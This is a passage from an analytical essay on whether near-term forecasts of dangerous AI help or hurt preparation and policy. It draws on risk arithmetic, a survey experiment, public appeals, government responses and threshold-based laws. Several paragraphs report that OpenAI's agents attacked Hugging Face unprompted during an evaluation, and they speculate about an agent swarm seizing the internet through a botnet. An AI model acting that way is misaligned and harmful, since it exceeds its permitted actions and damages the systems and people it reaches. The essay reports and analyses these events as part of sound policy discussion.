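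McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. McAleese uses Ord's estimates to put the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003 percentage points a year. If these were the only other dangers, a one-year delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

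An aligned superintelligence might also protect people from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese puts the combined existential risk from these at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, still much less than the one point that a year of alignment research would remove.

The case for delay would weaken as alignment research brought diminishing returns. Suppose each year of research removes 2% of the remaining risk from AI. The first year would then reduce that risk from 50% to 49%, as in McAleese's estimate, but later years would reduce it by less. After about 120 years, another year of delay would add more risk from other sources than it removed from AI. This fits McAleese's view that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise.

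All these figures are very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out some other effects of delay. McAleese notes that a war could make cooperation on safety harder, and delay would also lead to the deaths that Bostrom counts in his model.

On McAleese's original figures, a later date lowers the risk only because researchers keep working. If AI arrives in 30 years and researchers work throughout, the risk is 20%, but if they use the late date as a reason to wait ten years before starting, it is 30%. The ten-year wait would add no risk only if AI took at least 60 years to arrive, since researchers could then still complete the 50 years of work that McAleese thinks the problem needs.

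### What urgency requires

A problem is not urgent just because preparing for it takes a long time. Preparation that takes 50 years can wait if AI is certain to take at least 500 years to arrive. Starting now may even be too late to help. If preparation takes 60 years and is useless until complete, a ten-year wait matters only if AI arrives between 60 and 70 years from now, because people would be unprepared for any earlier arrival whether or not they waited.

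A single predicted date is not enough either. People need a rough distribution of dates, though not all of it, because the harm from waiting depends on the chance that AI arrives earlier or later than predicted. If only finished preparation helps, the harm from a ten-year wait depends on the chance that AI arrives after work begun now would be complete but before work begun in ten years would be. People must also estimate how much more effective the later work would be.

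The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023 suggest how much risk a delay could add. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of their wider set of bad outcomes comes to about 1 percentage point per decade for the sceptics and 4.5 for the concerned group. If finished preparation could prevent all these outcomes, finishing it ten years later, but still before 2100, would add that much risk. The sceptics would have less reason to hurry, but a one-point increase in the chance of such a disaster could still justify starting cheap preparations now, especially training and institution-building that would remain useful if their forecasts were wrong.

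## Whether near-term dates help or hinder political action

Much of this preparation depends on governments, and a near date might make them more willing to act. Voters and politicians tend to put off dealing with distant problems. A senator who faces an election in two years has little reason to spend effort on a danger in 2100, but might act on one in 2028.

A near date could also backfire. If it passes and nothing happens, people may stop believing whoever gave it, even about parts of the argument that never depended on the date. And a government that believes the date may try to build the AI before its rivals do, instead of slowing down.

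### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates alarm people more. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing, with a different year for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group received no timeline. Participants then rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

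According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), nearer dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of these policies. The three texts taken together made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the text with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Oddly, this was worry about losing a job within the next decade, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than 2026. If so, a near date can lose credibility before it passes.

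Menon and Zhang's experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 610 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two dates, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It also concerned jobs, and people may react differently to a warning that humanity will lose control of its future. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments covered existential risk but did not vary the date. Menon and Zhang's appears to be the only published experiment that varies when advanced AI will arrive, and nobody seems to have run one on politicians.

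### Appeals with and without dates

Public appeals about AI have handled dates in different ways. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement about extinction that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed. The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, which gained over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made his own appeal that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

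| Appeal | Date or period | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | None | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None, but companies "could be close" to automating AI research | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI |
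| Amodei, September 2026 | 6–12 months until AI agents could take over the internet | Outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordination among democracies, then global coordination |

Leaving a date out of their open letter helped employees of frontier AI labs agree on it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the letter for distinguishing preparation for a slowdown from an immediate slowdown, so that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to act. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed and said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, signed and said many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Ball might not have signed if the letter had included Wolfe's two-year timeframe.

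As a result, the letter made a weaker request. Soares complained that it was "softpedaling", and that saying society "may need" to buy time understated a danger that could destroy humanity.

Amodei used a near date to explain why companies should slow down now. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it would not disempower humanity. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

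He also wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Someone who agrees that AI is dangerous may therefore reject an appeal that comes too early. His objection that the extra time would have been of little use is different from the complaint that people ignore distant risks.

### What governments did

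Within six months of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which gave no date for the danger, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The Statement on Superintelligence was less successful. In November 2026, Representative Greg Casar was still calling for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

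President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he treats leadership in AI as a contest with China. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) calls Trump's approach "all gas, no brakes" and agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook".

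On 29 September, about two weeks after his refusal, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, assign a team to check those controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

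Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027, about a month before the period Amodei warned about begins.

This sequence cannot show that Amodei's date produced the accord, or that it failed to persuade Trump. His essay gave a date and described the attack on Hugging Face, and either could have influenced people. Alberto notes that safety concerns had already become mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The appeals also came from different people, and a politician may respond differently to a chief executive than to an academic. People are also more likely to give near dates when AI is visibly improving,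 and that improvement might lead governments to act even without a date.

The US government had intervened more forcefully before the employees' letter, in response to what particular systems could do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities.

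Voters also responded to data centres, which they could already see. In the midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined AI with data centres, so it does not show how many people were worried about losing control of AI. But anyone who objects to a data centre's use of electricity and water has a reason to vote against it, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

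### AI 2027 and the cost of a missed date

The best-known dated warning is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the American government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China might not pause.

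In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in their scenario, AI 2027. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that progress on measurable quantities had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years away would take about three. The difference hardly matters to a government that needs ten years to prepare. But if superintelligence arrives in late 2028, people who remember only the title AI 2027 will think the scenario was wrong.

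The title of AI 2027 also made its forecast look more definite than it was. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 at publication, and by late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. Critics were rejecting such forecasts before 2027 arrived. In August 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that predictions of a rapid take-off had proved wrong because the leading companies' models still performed about equally well. Their similar performance was evidence against one model quickly leaving the others behind, but it did not show that all of them would remain safe.

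A missed date can damage a forecaster's reputation even if the forecast was good. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, and a forecaster correctly says so at the start of every year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after five years is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. In that case, many people would remember the forecaster's five accurate warnings as false alarms.

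Giving the probability along with the date would reduce this problem, though a headline may leave the probability out. An undated claim avoids the problem because it sets no deadline.

### Dates and racing

Vance's worry about China shows how a near date can encourage racing. A one-year lead matters little in a contest that will last fifty years, because the other side has time to catch up, but it may decide a contest that will end in two. A government that believes the near date therefore has more reason to protect its lead and less reason to slow down alone.

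A near date makes finishing first more important only to people who think winning the race is worth something. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner will control the AI. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with present techniques, everyone loses, including the country that built it. For that person, a near date makes an agreement to stop more urgent.

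People who expect powerful AI soon disagree about whether to pause its development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

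Persuading governments that the date is later would not necessarily stop them from racing. Trump's remark contains no date, and governments may still try to win a race that they expect to be long.

### Rules that need no date

Lawmakers can write rules that take effect when a developer or a model crosses a threshold, instead of predicting when AI will become dangerous. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed an early version for AI companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all resume only after taking adequate safety precautions.

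Existing rules and proposals use several kinds of trigger:

- *Computing power and revenue.* California's SB 53 covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to use closely similar tests. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI safety, SB 315.
- *Training cost and revenue.* The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.
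- *Capability.* The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, describes a critical level of self-improvement. A model reaches it if, for example, it can produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law with two further triggers. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An expert agency would set these thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

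People who disagree about dates can support the same rule if it takes effect only when an AI system reaches a set level of capability. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 may think the rule is essential, while someone who expects it in 2200 may think the rule is harmless because no system will reach that level for a long time. Thresholds based on money or computing power are less likely to win support from both, because today's leading companies can already meet them. Someone who expects no danger for two centuries would have to accept precautions now.

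### How timing returns

Threshold rules do not need a predicted date, but lawmakers have to pass them early enough to be in force when they are needed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but it takes effect in January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature voted.

The sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws do not think legislation alone will be fast enough. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI was likely to advance faster than governments were acting. They asked the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development that outsiders could verify. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The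 Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

How much a rule achieves also depends on when it begins. Lifland estimates that a rule requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He considers both figures highly uncertain. If the same rule began after AI had automated AI research, it could not delay that step.

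A legal threshold based on training cost can depend on a guess about timing. Suppose a dangerous system costs $900 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, it would cost $100 million, and soon after that it would no longer meet the training-cost test in the AI Kill Switch Act. A fixed threshold might therefore cover dangerous systems if they arrive in 2027 but miss them if they arrive in 2035. Lawmakers can let an agency revise the figure, but the agency then has to act in time.

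A revenue test that requires a system to have earned $500 million in the previous year may also apply too late, because the system could become dangerous before it earns anything. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

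A capability threshold would avoid the problems with cost and revenue, but only if tests revealed the capability before the model could do harm. Anyone who accepts the Checkpoints argument and plans to wait for warning signs faces the same difficulty.

The FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress, would in its original form stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. This also gives supporters of stronger state laws a reason to act soon, regardless of when dangerous AI arrives. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that give more protection.

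Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a federal threshold rule will therefore need either his consent or a substantial number of Republican votes. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 has to win one or the other, and can't wait for a more sympathetic president as someone who expects it in 2040 could.
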